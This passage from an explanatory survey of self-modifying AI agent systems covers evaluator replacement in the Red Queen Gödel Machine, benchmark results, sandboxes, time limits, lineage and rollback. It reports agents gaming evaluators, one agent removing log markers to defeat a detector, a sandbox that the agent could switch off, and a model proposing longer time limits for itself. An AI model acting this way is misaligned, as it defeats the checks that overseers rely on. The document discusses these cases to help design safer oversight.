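| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
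| Both | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that the procedure for making changes had improved. However, the task agents started at 0 because their answers were in the wrong format, so much of the gain may come from the meta agent fixing the format. The learned procedure helped the system reach a good score sooner. But after 200 rounds in which the whole system could keep modifying itself, it scored 0.64 with the transferred agents and 0.61 from scratch, and the difference was not significant.

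Some improvements made the agents better at checking themselves. The agents wrote code to track scores across generations and record what had worked. One check for lopsided predictions caught a paper reviewer that accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%. But these checks sit inside code that the agent can edit, so a later change could remove them.

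Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator outside the agent's reach, partly to prevent cheating. In a separate experiment, they let the agent rewrite the parent-selection rule, which initially chose parents at random. In every run the agents added a bonus for neglected variants, much as GPT-4 had in STOP. The average test score on paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the usual handwritten rule. None of these differences was significant, so there is little reason yet to let agents control parent selection.

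### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: an evaluator that changes between epochs

Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no test suite, but a language model can judge it. If that judge stays fixed, agents may learn to please it rather than write better papers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the judges improve alongside the agents.

Their system, RQGM, divides the search into periods called epochs:

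1. At the start of an epoch, RQGM freezes one evaluator, which scores the agents until the epoch ends.
2. During the epoch, the search also produces new evaluators. RQGM scores these on an anchor, which is a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as papers with known acceptance decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor. To allow for luck, RQGM compares a low percentile of each evaluator's likely accuracy, much as HGM does when it picks its final agent.
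4. RQGM erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents' code and saved outputs, and rescores old agents only when it needs them.

An agent therefore can't raise its score by changing the judge during an epoch. The anchor also limits how much worse a new judge can be. If $Q$ is an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor and $\eta$ is the largest error in measuring it, choosing the evaluator with the highest measured accuracy guarantees

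$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

If each evaluator's measured score can be off by up to three percentage points, a replacement could be at most six points worse than the evaluator it replaces. Several such losses could add up over many epochs, like the gradual decline in medical software. Measuring each evaluator exactly on the full anchor would prevent this.

Iacob and colleagues compared RQGM with HGM-H, which combines HGM's search with hyperagents and keeps its evaluators fixed. The "similar cost" column shows RQGM's agent at about the same search cost as HGM-H for papers, and at nearly twice the cost for proofs:

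| Task | HGM-H | RQGM, similar cost | RQGM, best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long software-engineering tasks) | 75.0% | – | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | 69.9% | – | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by AI reviewers | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

On the two coding benchmarks, RQGM used an AI code reviewer in addition to ordinary tests. On DeepSWE, it used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and nearly matched the 83.0% that the unmodified model scored at high effort. The DeepSWE scores are all consistent with whole numbers of passes out of 112 attempts, which would make RQGM's 7.1-point lead over HGM-H a difference of eight passes. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.5 points, so the lead is encouraging but not conclusive.

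The proof results are weaker. The panel that graded the proofs included RQGM's own grader. Without that grader, RQGM's best prover averaged 4.03, compared with 4.08 for a human-designed prover and 3.60 for HGM-H. The human-designed prover also earned full marks more often, 55.0% of the time compared with 48.3%.

RQGM's paper writer did better with all four AI reviewers on the panel, including two from outside this search. This makes it less likely that the writer had merely learned one judge's preferences. But no human reviewer saw the papers, so the experiment can't show whether they were better science.

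An experiment on bias shows why a judge may need to change. The HGM-H reviewer accepted AI-written papers between 1.42 and 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. After RQGM replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted 32% of papers in the human-written dataset and 29% to 31% of those by RQGM's writers. It agreed with 80% of the real acceptance decisions, which made it slightly less accurate than the HGM-H reviewer.

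Equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and nobody measured whether they are. The method rewards a reviewer for rejecting every paper in the collection, including any that deserved acceptance. It also changes the standard for choosing a reviewer, so the chosen reviewer may be less accurate on the original anchor.

Another possible weakness of RQGM is that its agents and evaluators share code. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted changes affected code that both the coder and the reviewer used. Sharing makes the search more efficient, since one edit can improve both. It could also give both the same blind spot, which the anchor would reveal only if its examples tested for it. RQGM therefore still depends on a fixed evaluator, which consists of the labelled examples and the code that scores judges against them.

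### Sandboxes and time limits

The DGM ran its agents in isolated containers with strict time limits and limited network access. People monitored the results and code changes, and the archive recorded each variant's origin. Zhang and colleagues did not use the resulting agents in real development work and found no sign of malicious behaviour. The Hyperagents experiments used similar precautions and added limits on memory and computing. Those agents had no general internet access but could install common software packages from a mirror.

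A sandbox limits the damage a bad change can do to other systems, but it does not stop an agent from cheating inside the sandbox, as the agent that removed the log markers did. The sandbox also has to be outside the agent's control. STOP's sandbox was a setting in the code that GPT-4 was rewriting, so one edit could turn it off. If other software starts and controls the container, an agent would have to find a weakness in it to escape, which is much harder than changing a setting, although more capable agents may be better at it.

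Time limits stop endless loops and cap the resources each attempt uses. They need the same protection, since SIFT's diagnosis model proposed extending them. They also affect which changes are kept, because a change that makes an agent check its work more carefully may use up the time allowed, and the acceptance rule will then reject it.

### Recorded lineage and rollback

A recorded lineage helps developers find when a fault appeared. The agent that defeated the detector was two modifications away from the starting agent, so a person could read both changes and see what had happened. In a longer search, someone has to decide which changes to read, and a high score is a poor guide because it can result from either success or cheating. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may eventually change faster than people can audit them.

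An archive also gives developers an earlier version to return to. But it keeps flawed variants too, and these can become parents again. In the DGM, a variant that got a high score by cheating is more likely than most to become a parent.

When developers discover a fault, they therefore need to go back to an older version and also find every descendant that inherited the fault, then either fix those variants or exclude them from the draw. If the evaluator was wrong, other scores in the archive may be wrong as well. Developers could then follow RQGM's approach to replacing a judge by keeping the code, erasing the scores that depended on the faulty evaluator, and retesting old variants before building on them.

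Restoring an agent's earlier code may not restore its earlier behaviour if its saved memory stays in place. Some hyperagents wrote notes to a memory file, and in Shao and colleagues' experiments, saved memories made agents less safe while the model stayed the same. A rollback has to cover memory, settings and installed packages as well as code.

Rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done outside the sandbox. In the customer-service simulation, deleting the memory that led the agent to give unreasonable refunds would probably stop them, but a real shop would already have lost the money. Nor would restoring an old version recall an email the agent had sent, make an exposed password secret again or recover a database deleted without a backup. These effects build up the longer a bad change goes unnoticed, so the ability to restore an old version doesn't justify testing a new one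 less carefully before it starts real work.
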